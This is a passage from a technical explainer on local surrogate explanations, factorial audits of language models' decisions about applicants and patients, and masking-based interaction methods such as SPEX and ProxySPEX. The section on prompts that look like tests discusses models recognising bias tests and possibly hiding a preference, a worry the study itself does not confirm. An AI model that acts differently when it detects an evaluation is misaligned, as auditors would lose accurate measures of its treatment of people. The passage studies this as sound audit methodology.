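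The pull also weakens as the sample grows. In the two-input illustration, the outer points have a weight of about ⅛ each, so the case has 47% of the total weight with 10 queries but less than 2% with 500. Stadler and colleagues found that a larger sample increased the error in some of their examples, and they attribute the increase to this weakening.

### The test on one curve

The February 2025 version of Green LIME tests the design on a fifth-degree polynomial with one input, taken from OptiLIME. Stadler and colleagues placed 11 cases at equal intervals from 0 to 10 and explained each one 100 times with LIME and 100 times with the new design. Every explanation used 10 queries, one of which was the case itself. They chose the width for each case with OptiLIME's procedure, which gave values from 0.01 to 0.29, well below the default of 0.75.

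They measured the average squared difference between the line and the curve, giving more weight to places near the case. They also calculated the correlation between the two with the same weights. The last column below follows from the correlations and is not in their results.

| Case | Width | Error, LIME | Error, Green LIME | Correlation, LIME | Correlation, Green LIME | LIME runs in 100 with the wrong sign |
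|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0601 | 16,482 | 16,303 | 0.7388 | 0.9983 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.1079 | 16,466 | 16,312 | 0.9154 | 0.9535 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.0585 | 16,720 | 16,616 | 0.8159 | 0.9488 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.2854 | 19,112 | 18,564 | 0.9478 | 0.9478 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1780 | 26,762 | 24,335 | 0.9492 | 0.9492 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 34,171 | 34,165 | 0.3931 | 0.9587 | about 30 |
| 6 | 0.1807 | 24,685 | 21,200 | 0.9485 | 0.9485 | 0 |
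| 7 | 0.2490 | 30,341 | 25,904 | 0.9495 | 0.9495 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.0612 | 66,322 | 63,787 | 0.7605 | 0.9506 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.0731 | 48,246 | 37,971 | 0.9122 | 0.9502 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1504 | 180,577 | 244,295 | 0.9722 | 0.9722 | 0 |

With one input, every surrogate is a straight line. All rising lines have the same correlation with a given curve, and all falling lines have the negative of that value. If Green LIME found the right direction for case 0 in every run, its correlation of 0.9983 is the value for any correct run, and LIME's average of 0.7388 means that 13 of its 100 runs sloped the wrong way.

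All the wrong signs occur in the six cases with neighbourhood widths below 0.11. LIME draws its nine random queries with a standard deviation of 1, so at a width of 0.06, on average fewer than one has a weight above ⅛. The fitted line then depends mainly on the case itself and the closest query, which may lie beyond a bend. In the five cases with wider neighbourhoods, LIME got the sign right every time, so the design had no advantage on this measure.

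Green LIME had a lower error at 10 of the 11 cases, but the reduction was below 5% at six of them. The largest reduction was 21%, at case 9. At case 10 its error was 35% higher, and this increase outweighs the ten reductions combined. Stadler and colleagues attribute the increase to a boundary effect, because case 10 lies at the end of the interval on which they measure the error.

At case 5 the two errors are almost identical, although about 30 of LIME's runs gave a slope with the wrong sign. The curve hardly changes within such a narrow neighbourhood, so even a line with the wrong slope stays close to the curve. An analyst who judges a local surrogate only by its average error could therefore accept one that leads to the opposite of the right advice for the applicant.

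### Where the saving is worth having

This test compares the methods at the same number of queries, so it doesn't show how many more queries LIME would need to match the design. It also doesn't use a neural network. Stadler and colleagues expect larger differences in real applications, where the response is less smooth, which is plausible but needs testing. Their 2026 conference abstract still describes the method as covering tabular data, regression tasks and linear surrogates.

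LIME is also easy to beat when the neighbourhood is narrow, because most of its queries fall where they get very little weight. *Glime* (2023) proposes the simpler remedy of drawing the random queries from a local distribution. The analyst can, for example, draw them in proportion to LIME's weights and then weight them all equally. On a smooth curve, nine such draws would seldom reach past a bend, and most of the wrong signs in the table would probably disappear. Comparing the optimal design with this method would show how much of the gain comes from the design and how much from staying near the case.

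Designed queries should have a larger advantage when there are many inputs. A linear surrogate of ten inputs has 11 coefficients, and a design with two queries per input plus the case itself uses 21 queries, whereas Stadler and colleagues mention 5,000 as a possible sample size for LIME. If the analyst wants a width of 1, a typical random draw in ten dimensions has a weight of only exp(−5), or 0.007, so she would need a great many draws. Some inputs don't suit a symmetric design, though. A yes/no input has no value on the other side of "yes", and if the case is an 18-year-old, the mirror image of a query with an older age may be a child.

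The more serious limitation is that the theory of Stadler and colleagues assumes the bias, meaning the systematic misfit between the line and the network, is negligible. Their criterion then minimises random error. For a fixed network, however, misfit is the only error, and treating the network's small ripples as noise is reasonable only if the line follows the larger shape. Whether it does depends on the width, which they openly assume is well chosen. They chose the widths in their test by running LIME repeatedly, a method they call inefficient and unsuitable for a network that takes a lot of computation to query. The figure of 10 queries per explanation therefore excludes the queries used to choose the width, which may outnumber those 10.

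*ABLE* (2025) lists stability and fidelity as separate requirements for a local explanation, and the income example shows why a designed experiment can be stable without being faithful. Queries at 40,000 and 50,000 give a slope of −3 points per 5,000 every time the analyst repeats them. Queries at 30,000 and 60,000 give +5 every time, and queries at 35,000 and 55,000 give exactly zero, so she would conclude that income doesn't matter. With random draws, she would at least have seen the runs disagree and known that something was wrong.

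She can restore the warning by using some of the saved queries to test other widths. The three pairs and the case take only seven queries, and the slopes of −3, 0 and +5 show that no single line describes the effect of income on this applicant. Choosing queries one at a time may save more. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) picks each new query to be close to the case and informative about the most uncertain coefficients. But its width also enters only through the weights, so an analyst who uses it should still compare several widths.

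## Factorial tests of language models' decisions about people

The networks in the earlier examples take numbers as inputs, but a language model takes text. To experiment on one, an analyst writes a short description of a case, called a vignette, and leaves blanks for the facts she wants to vary. The blanks are the factors, and the words that fill them are the levels. If the vignette ends by asking whether the bank should approve a loan, the model's answer is a recommendation, and she can fit a surrogate to the answers as before.

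### Seventy decisions about 135 people

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic used a language model to write 70 such scenarios, on topics including insurance, for *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. Each scenario had blanks for a person's age, gender and race, and a question to which "yes" was the favorable answer for that person. Nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five races gave 135 profiles, so the full factorial had 70 × 135 = 9,450 questions. The researchers put these to Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time.

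They recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes" and converted it to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 95% has log-odds of about 3. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which suits a surrogate that adds effects together. Adding 10 percentage points to a probability of 95% would give an impossible 105%, but adding 1 to its log-odds gives 98%. Log-odds are also close to what the network computes. A language model assigns each possible next word a number called a logit, and the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are the difference between the two words' logits.

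Some scenarios get a "yes" for almost everyone and others for hardly anyone. A mixed-effects regression allows for this by splitting each coefficient into a fixed effect, which all scenarios share, and a random effect, which is one scenario's departure from it. Suppose x is 0 for a white applicant and 1 for a Black applicant. In a loan scenario their log-odds are 2.0 and 2.6, and in a visa scenario they are −1.0 and −0.8. Then

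loan: log-odds = (0.5 + 1.5) + (0.4 + 0.2)x

visa: log-odds = (0.5 − 1.5) + (0.4 − 0.2)x

The fixed effects are 0.5 and 0.4, and the other numbers are the scenarios' own terms. Because the groups are coded 0 and 1, the 0.4 is the full average difference between them. Coding them −1 and +1 would halve the coefficient. Fitted values would differ slightly from these because the method treats the scenario terms as random draws and shrinks uncertain ones towards zero.

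The 1.5 and −1.5 measure how readily the model answers yes in each scenario, whoever the applicant is. The 0.2 and −0.2 measure how much more or less race matters in each scenario than on average. A report that gives only the 0.4 omits this variation. If race added 1 to the log-odds in half of the scenarios and subtracted 1 in the other half, the average would be zero, although race affected every answer. The average is also a poor guide to how many decisions change. The loan effect is three times the visa effect in log-odds, but the two raise the probability of a yes by similar amounts, from 88% to 93% for the loan and from 27% to 31% for the visa.

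The 70 scenarios also make a significance test possible. A fixed network has no random error to compare effects with, but an analyst can treat the scenarios as a sample of the decisions people might ask about and use the variation among them instead. If the effect of race had a standard deviation of 1 across scenarios, its average over all 70 would have a standard error of 1/√70, or about 0.12. This standard error applies to real decisions only if the scenarios resemble them, and a language model wrote the scenarios.

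### The estimated effects

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and was less favourable to people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues show the individual estimates in charts. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) give exact figures for the same 70 scenarios on two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. They started from a white man of 60 and changed one attribute at a time. The table gives the average change in log-odds.

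| Change from a white man of 60 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Non-binary | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| Black | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| Asian | +0.15 | +0.69 |
| Hispanic | +0.23 | +0.77 |
| Native American | +0.19 | +0.89 |
| Aged 20 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| Aged 40 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Aged 80 | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Aged 100 | −0.16 | −0.72 |

The effects are mostly in the same directions as those found for Claude 2.0, and they are larger in the larger model. The discussion below covers whether they are larger than the effect of any other small edit to the text.

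A compact surrogate can mislead, as the results for age show. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) still uses the benchmark's regression, which has four coefficients for race, two for gender and only one for age. A straight line fitted to the larger Llama model's results at the nine ages falls by about 0.10 per decade, or 0.41 from 20 to 60 and again from 60 to 100. The actual changes are −0.06 and −0.72. Age has little effect on this model's decisions until 60, so a single coefficient would wrongly spread the penalty to younger people.

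The seven coefficients also leave out interactions, such as whether age counts more against women. The 135 profiles are enough to estimate these interactions. Yang and colleagues used only 15 of the profiles because they changed one attribute at a time, so they can't estimate interactions from their data.

### Emergency patients with 32 descriptions

In April 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a far larger test in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six for every combination of model, case and background. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic.

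According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, which held after corrections for testing many hypotheses at once.

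Readers can't judge a ratio of six without the base rate, since rising from 1% to 6% is very different from rising from 10% to 60%. The direction is also harder to interpret than in the Anthropic test, where "yes" always helped the person, because an extra invasive procedure may be better care or an unnecessary risk.

Readers may also infer different things from the same clinical text when the patient's description changes. For example, a doctor might reasonably hesitate to discharge a homeless patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. This is most convincing where the description has no plausible bearing on the complaint, as when a patient's income affects whether a scan is recommended.

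The researchers used a list of 32 descriptions rather than a full factorial design. Five two-level factors would also give 32 combinations, but income alone has three levels, so a full factorial would have a multiple of three. With a list, each description can be compared with a reference, but an interaction, such as between race and homelessness, can be detected only if the list includes the attributes both separately and together.

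### Every combination

A test from October 2026 did use all 32 combinations of five two-level factors, on much newer models. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, varied gender, race (Black or white), age (young or old), citizenship (Western or non-Western) and education (with or without an undergraduate degree). The profiles applied for a loan, a final job interview or a flat, with the same finances or work record each time. Each of 18 models rated every profile ten times from 0 to 100 in each setting, for a total of 17,280 ratings.

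| Average change in rating | Loan | Job interview | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | +0.53 | +0.37 | +0.72 |
| Black instead of white | +0.94 | +1.14 | +1.62 |
| Degree instead of none | +1.54 | +2.13 | +1.22 |
| Old instead of young | −0.41 | −0.38 | −0.09 |
| Non-Western instead of Western | −0.61 | +0.20 | −0.03 |

The effects of gender, race and age are small, but their directions match those from 2023. The average effect of citizenship over the three settings is −0.15, which describes none of them well. In the loan setting, the confidence interval just includes zero. Averages over models also hide differences. All 18 models favoured Black applicants for jobs and flats, but only 14 did for loans, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black loan applicants lower than white ones.

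Chupilkin emphasises a combination of attributes. White men without a degree had the lowest average of the eight groups defined by gender, race and education in all three settings. The main effects alone predict this almost exactly. The average loan rating was 77.29, and a white man without a degree is at the lower level of all three factors, so a surrogate without interactions gives him

77.29 − (0.53 + 0.94 + 1.54)/2 = 75.79

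The actual average was 75.87. The same calculation is off by 0.15 points for jobs and 0.11 for flats. White men without degrees come last because three separate effects add up, and the averages show little sign of an extra penalty for the combination. Individual interactions could still cancel each other out in this sum, as they did for the lender's analyst. With all 32 profiles, Chupilkin could estimate each interaction, but the published regression contains only main effects.

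The gap between this group and the highest-rated one, Black women with degrees, was about 3 to 4 points. Whether a gap of that size affects an applicant's outcome depends on where a bank or landlord sets the cut-off. In the hiring setting, 14% of ratings were 100, so a favoured applicant often had no room to score higher, and the measured gaps may be smaller than the true ones.

### A balanced fraction

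Dropping half of the 32 profiles by the usual product rule would have avoided 8,640 ratings without confounding the main effects and pairwise interactions with each other. The reduction is greater when factors have more levels. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank four candidates in one request. They wanted to compare four racial groups, signalled by names, without making the comparison obvious, so the candidates also had to differ in quality. Their positions in the list had to vary too, because a model may favour whoever comes first.

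Race, quality and position have four levels each, which makes 64 combinations. A Graeco-Latin square covers them in a balanced way with 16 candidates, or four requests. One such square, with 1 as the weakest quality and 4 as the strongest, is:

| Request | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| 2 | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
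| 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| 4 | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Every group appears once at each quality level and once in each position, so neither quality nor position can explain a difference between the groups' averages. However, testing fewer combinations than a full factorial causes aliasing. If coming first helped weak candidates more than strong ones, that interaction would be mixed into the estimates for race.

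Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, although the data don't rule out that the two effects are equal.

A rerun with reworded instructions used a subset of applications that lacked this balance. Black candidates seemed to do worse by 0.32, but their names were on weaker applications, with an average baseline rating of 2.96 against 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

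### Random profiles

Political scientists often describe people or policies by so many attributes that no respondent could judge every combination, so they draw the profiles at random, which they call a conjoint experiment. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), for example, each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems described by six attributes, such as the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, and chose one system from each pair.

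Researchers usually report the average marginal component effect. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines it as the average effect of one level of an attribute against another, with the joint distribution of the other attributes held equal. In a two-level design that gives every combination equal weight, it is the main effect. Otherwise it depends on which profiles the researcher draws. In the loan network of the worked example, the higher income adds 30 points for someone with ten years in the job and 10 for a newcomer. The average effect is 20 if half of the profiles are newcomers, but 12 if 90% are. An analyst who knows what real applicants look like can draw profiles in the same proportions, so that the average describes those applicants.

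Random profiles don't balance the attributes exactly, which adds error. Suppose the analyst gives that network 100 random profiles, half with each income, and subtracts one average score from the other. The estimate of 20 points has a standard error of about 2, because the other three attributes happen to differ between the halves. Testing all 16 combinations gives exactly 20. With random profiles, however, adding attributes doesn't by itself increase the error, and she can stop after any number of queries. The comparison below is for ten two-level attributes.

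| Choice of profiles | Profiles per scenario | What it estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,024 | All effects and interactions at the chosen levels | Number of queries |
| Balanced fraction | 128 | Main effects and pairwise interactions | Errors if interactions among more attributes are large |
| Random | Any number | Average effects, and a few interactions if the sample is large | Sampling error |

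With 70 scenarios and ten answers to each question, testing every combination would take 716,800 queries, and testing the fraction would take 89,600. When there are only three attributes, as in the Anthropic test, it is practical to test every combination. Random profiles make more sense when there are many attributes with several levels each, especially if the analyst cares mainly about averages.

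### Rewording as a comparison

Changing "man" to "woman" in a prompt changes its wording as well as its meaning, and language models react to small changes of any kind. Yang and colleagues show this with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%.

They then applied the same comparison to the 70 decision scenarios. For each change of race, gender or age, they had a language model paraphrase the original scenario, altering about as many words as the demographic edit had. None of the 14 demographic changes moved either Llama model's outputs significantly more than the matching paraphrases did, even though stating that the person was Black had raised the larger model's log-odds by 1.00 on average.

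The null result is weaker evidence against discrimination than it may seem, because all the measures in this test ignore which person a change favours. Suppose that stating the person's race adds 1 to the log-odds in each of two scenarios, while a paraphrase adds 1 in one and subtracts 1 in the other. Both edits move the output by the same amount each time, but the paraphrase's effects average to zero, while stating race favours the same group both times. A test that compares only the size of the changes would find no difference between the two edits, but a regression that includes their direction would find one.

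Yang and colleagues use such a regression on another dataset, where models infer people's occupations from short biographies, and detect a clear gender bias. For the decision scenarios, they report only non-directional tests, so the average of +1.00 could still reflect a consistent preference. But the paraphrases show that a changed answer in a single case does not prove that race or gender caused the change.

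A more direct precaution is to write each vignette in several ways and treat the wording as another factor. When Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their scenarios in different styles, the effects kept the same direction but varied in size, and were generally larger when the text was emotional.

### Random variation in the answers

A language model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same prompt. The analyst can avoid this problem by reading the logits for "yes" and "no", which are the same every time, but some providers don't reveal them. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, its probability of "yes" also depends on the reasoning it writes. In either case, the analyst has to repeat each query and count how often the model answers "yes".

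A few repeats give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers "yes". If the true probability is 50%, the share of "yes" in ten answers has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and the difference between two profiles has a standard error of 22 points. Averaging that difference over 70 scenarios reduces the error to 2.7 points. Ten repeats can therefore be enough to estimate an average effect but far too few to support a claim about one scenario.

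On another medical benchmark, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each version of 100 cases to measure random variation. Swapping the patient's gender changed the larger Llama model's answers by more than random variation on two of three tasks, but had no such effect on the smaller model, whose answers varied more. Repeated sampling accounts for chance but not for the effect of rewording a case. In 12 of the 14 combinations of edit, task and model where an edit to the text changed answers by more than random variation, it changed them no more than a paraphrase did.

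### Names in place of stated attributes

Few real loan files state the applicant's race, but a name can suggest it. Field experiments on hiring send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the name, and several studies of language models also vary only the name. Tamkin and colleagues also ran their scenarios with names in place of stated race and gender, and found smaller effects.

The direction of the effect also depends on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, each on about 24,000 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, favoured the white names. Later models showed no difference or favoured the Black names.

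Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 names on 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated the applications one at a time, made yes/no decisions about them, and ranked them. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Job applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

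They also checked whether the experiment could detect a difference by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero, so they could have missed a small bias in triage. Their results also don't contradict Omar's, because some of Omar's largest medical differences were for patients described as unhoused or gay, which a model can't infer from a name.

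Names may have a smaller effect because the model treats people more equally when race is only implied, or because it doesn't connect the name with a race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether it makes that connection. Names also suggest social class, so if a model rates one name lower than another, the experiment can't separate the effect of race from that of class. The two change together, like income and debt in the lender's old records. Stating race and education separately, as Chupilkin did, distinguishes their effects but makes the application less realistic.

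### Prompts that look like tests

An unrealistic prompt may also reveal its purpose. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models some requests that contained the same application under four names, one for each racial group. They later showed each model its request in a new session and asked what it was for. The models identified it as a test of fairness or bias every time in a multiple-choice question, and 89% of the time in their own words. The models had ranked all four candidates equal in every such request.

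The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and equal ranks are the sensible answer when applications are otherwise identical. The ties therefore don't show that the models recognised the test and hid a preference. They give no information about bias in either direction, so the estimates for rankings had to come from the disguised requests in the Graeco-Latin squares.

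The disguise seems to have worked. When the models answered in their own words, they named fairness for only 2% of the disguised requests. In a multiple-choice question, they called 70% of the disguised requests fairness tests, but they also chose that answer for 74% of requests that contained no contrast between groups, apparently because the options suggested it. Even the answers in their own words were given afterwards, and a model's earlier ranking could have depended on features that it doesn't mention.

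Chupilkin's prompts state race, gender, age group and citizenship in one sentence before a short list of finances, and models may well recognise them as tests too. The effects are still causal, because replacing "White" with "Black" changed the average rating while the rest of the text stayed fixed. But a bank would add its own instructions, send whole documents and perhaps let the model reason first, and any of these could change the effect. Tamkin and colleagues reduced the differences by adding instructions to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal. To learn how a bank's system treats applicants, an auditor has to vary the applications inside that system, with its own prompt and cut-off.

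## Explaining language models with hundreds of inputs

The tests in the last section varied a few facts in a short vignette. An analyst may also want to know which parts of a long text led a language model to its answer. She can treat each word, sentence or retrieved document as a factor with two levels, present (+1) or masked (−1). Masking a word means replacing it with a marker with no content. The response is a number that the model computes for the masked text. The main difficulty is the number of factors, since a 400-word review can be masked in 2⁴⁰⁰ ways and has 79,800 pairs of words.

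*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for texts of this length. Its successor, ProxySPEX, discussed earlier as a competitor of CUBE, needs less computation.

### Masking as a two-level design

Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as their running example. Masking "never" changes the model's score from positive to negative. Suppose the scores for masking "never" and "fails" are as follows (the numbers are invented).

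| "never" | "fails" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 3 |
| present | masked | −1 |
| masked | present | −1 |
| masked | masked | 1 |

With x₁ for "never" and x₂ for "fails", the surrogate is

score = 0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5x₁x₂

Without the last term, it would explain only 0.5/2.75 = 18% of the variance. It would also present "never" and "fails" as two mildly positive words, as methods that score each word separately do in the running example. These multipliers are the factorial coefficients of the general expansion in the worked example. Kang and colleagues call them Fourier coefficients, and other authors call them Walsh-Hadamard coefficients. Kang and colleagues code a present word as −1, so their coefficients for terms with an odd number of words have the opposite sign.

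For a classifier, the response is the logit of one class. For a model that generates an answer, Kang and colleagues record the probability of its original answer given the masked text. A surrogate for this response can show which sentences support the answer, but not what the model would have answered without them.

### Recovering coefficients from merged sums

SPEX builds its masks from random labels, much as CUBE does, so each estimate is a sum of many coefficients. CUBE treats all but one of the coefficients in a sum as error. SPEX assumes that nearly all coefficients are close to zero, so most sums contain at most one large coefficient, which it then identifies.

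Suppose only three of the 64 coefficients for the six-word sentence are nonzero: 6 for "never" × "fails", 4 for "impress" and 2 for "acting". The analyst draws two sets of three-digit labels.

| Word | Label in fraction 1 | Label in fraction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Her | 100 | 100 |
| acting | 010 | 010 |
| never | 001 | 001 |
| fails | 110 | 011 |
| to | 101 | 110 |
| impress | 111 | 111 |

The eight masks in each fraction give eight sums of eight coefficients each. In fraction 1, the labels of "never" and "fails" combine to 111, the label of "impress", so their interaction is added to the coefficient of "impress". In fraction 2, the labels combine to 010, the label of "acting", so the interaction is added to the coefficient of "acting".

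She then repeats each fraction, reversing one word's level in every mask. This changes the sign of every coefficient that involves the word. She does this for "fails", "to" and "impress". Four of the 16 sums are not zero.

| Sum | Original masks | "fails" reversed | "to" reversed | "impress" reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction 1, label 010 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fraction 1, label 111 | 10 | −2 | 10 | 2 |
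| Fraction 2, label 010 | 8 | −4 | 8 | 8 |
| Fraction 2, label 111 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

If only one coefficient in a sum is large, reversing a word can change the sum's sign but not its size. The sums in the first and last rows fit this pattern. The last sum changes sign only when "impress" is reversed. Of its eight coefficients, only the one for "impress" alone involves "impress" but neither "fails" nor "to", so the analyst sets that coefficient to 4. By the same reasoning, the analyst uses the first sum to set the coefficient for "acting" to 2.

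The values in the second row vary in size, so the row must contain more than one large coefficient. Subtracting the contribution of "impress" (4, 4, 4 and −4) leaves 6, −6, 6 and 6. This remainder has a constant size and changes sign only with "fails", which identifies "never" × "fails". Both fractions merged this interaction with other coefficients, but the analyst could recover it because each fraction merged it with different ones. Subtracting "acting" from the third row gives the same result.

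This took 64 queries, as many as the full factorial, so the method saves no queries for six words. For texts of 467 to 973 words, SPEX uses eight-digit labels, which give 256 masks. It draws three such fractions and runs each one 51 times, once in its original form and once under each of 50 reversals, for 39,168 queries in total. With 500 words and only 256 possible labels, some words must share a label, and only the reversals can distinguish them.

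Reversing one word at a time would take 500 reversals, so SPEX reverses groups of words. Each reversal shows whether a coefficient involves an odd number of the group's words. SPEX takes the groups from an error-correcting code, so that every set of up to five words has its own pattern of sign changes. The code also corrects some of the wrong signs that small coefficients in the same sum can cause. Kang and colleagues prove that the basic decoder succeeds if the number of words in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It is therefore guaranteed to correct up to three wrong signs for a pair, but none for a five-word interaction. SPEX also tries several likely corrections, so it can sometimes succeed beyond this limit.

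### How closely SPEX reproduces the answers

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. DistilBERT, a small classifier, judged whether film reviews were positive. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used several Wikipedia articles to answer questions (HotpotQA) and answered questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage (DROP). The factors were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two tasks. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 fresh random masks per text. "Pairwise regression" fits all the main effects and two-factor interactions at once.

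| Task | Inputs | SPEX | LIME | Pairwise regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | too slow |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

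For a text of up to 14 words, the planned number of SPEX queries exceeds the number of possible masks, so the perfect score in the first row is not evidence that the decoding works. In the middle range, pairwise regression does almost as well as SPEX, and slightly better on HotpotQA. Unlike pairwise regression, SPEX can still include interactions when there are too many pairs to list. How much this helps depends on the task. For DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX explains less than half of the variation, only five percentage points more than LIME.

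For reviews of 256 to 511 words, the surrogates have only 100 nonzero coefficients on average, so most words have no main effect. An analyst can read 100 terms, though Kang and colleagues admit that going through interactions by hand is slow.

HotpotQA also records which sentences people consider necessary for each answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences people had marked. Over the whole comparison, SPEX's highest-ranked sets contained a larger share of marked sentences than those of competing methods. However, a set of one marked sentence scores as well on this measure as a set of three, so the measure doesn't test whether the model combines them. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes the related objection that the human annotations are a flat list, while SPEX returns logical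 combinations.

### Reading interactions from trees

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the structured masks with random ones. It masks each input with probability one half, queries the model, and fits boosted trees to the responses. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their predictions.

A tree's coefficients can be calculated from its splits. Suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails", and its four final groups have the invented scores above. With "never" present, the scores 3 and −1 average 1 and half their difference is 2, so this branch is 1 + 2x₂. The other branch, with scores −1 and 1, is −x₂. At the first split, the average of the two branches is 0.5 + 0.5x₂, and half their difference is 0.5 + 1.5x₂. Multiplying the second expression by x₁ and adding the first gives the surrogate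 found earlier. ProxySPEX does this for every tree, adds the coefficients together and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the fidelity of the full set on reviews and captioned images.

A tree chooses each split to reduce the error at that point. If the response were only 1.5x₁x₂, the average score would be the same with "never" present or masked, so splitting on it would not reduce the error, and the tree might never reach the interaction. Main effects lead the tree to the right words, so ProxySPEX relies on hierarchy, the tendency of an important interaction to come with important effects of its subsets. This is close to the rule of effect heredity, which would have misled the lender's analyst. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten five-way interactions and no lower-order terms.

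Researchers tested whether language models are hierarchical by taking the sets of inputs with the largest coefficients for 20 reviews and 20 captioned images, removing one input at a time from each set, and checking whether the smaller set was also on the list. On average, it was more than 80% of the time. A high rate is easy to get, because a single word always counts as hierarchical if the constant is on the list. A list with the constant, two single words and one interaction between two other words would score 75%, even though neither word in the interaction is on the list by itself. A rate for interactions alone would be more informative. The surrogates used for the check also had an R² above 0.9, so the result may not apply to texts that sparse surrogates fit badly.

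The main comparison used 20 reviews, 50 HotpotQA questions, 50 DROP passages and 50 captioned images. It used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n queries for n inputs, or about 7,000 to 28,000 for a 400-word text and 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sentences. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a surrogate with only main effects, and the main-effects surrogate stopped improving as queries were added. SPEX was competitive with the main-effects surrogate only at the larger numbers of queries.

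ProxySPEX matched the fidelity of SPEX on the reviews and images with about a tenth of the queries. Because fitting the trees takes time, it was only about three times faster overall for reviews and five times faster for images. Butler and colleagues measured hierarchy in these same two tasks, and neither task uses a model that writes text. The trees also beat main effects on HotpotQA and DROP, which is indirect support for hierarchy in models that answer questions.

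Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) note in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions, which may differ from the network's. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the trees' interactions faster and can then use the same queries to correct them, by estimating the interactions in what the trees missed. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. But the correction is noisy, and the paper recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. With more inputs, the number of queries should be far larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of inputs and k is the size of the largest interactions estimated. For three-word interactions in a 400-word text, that means far more than 160,000 queries, so an analyst of long texts usually has to accept the trees' interactions uncorrected.

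### Explaining a wrong answer

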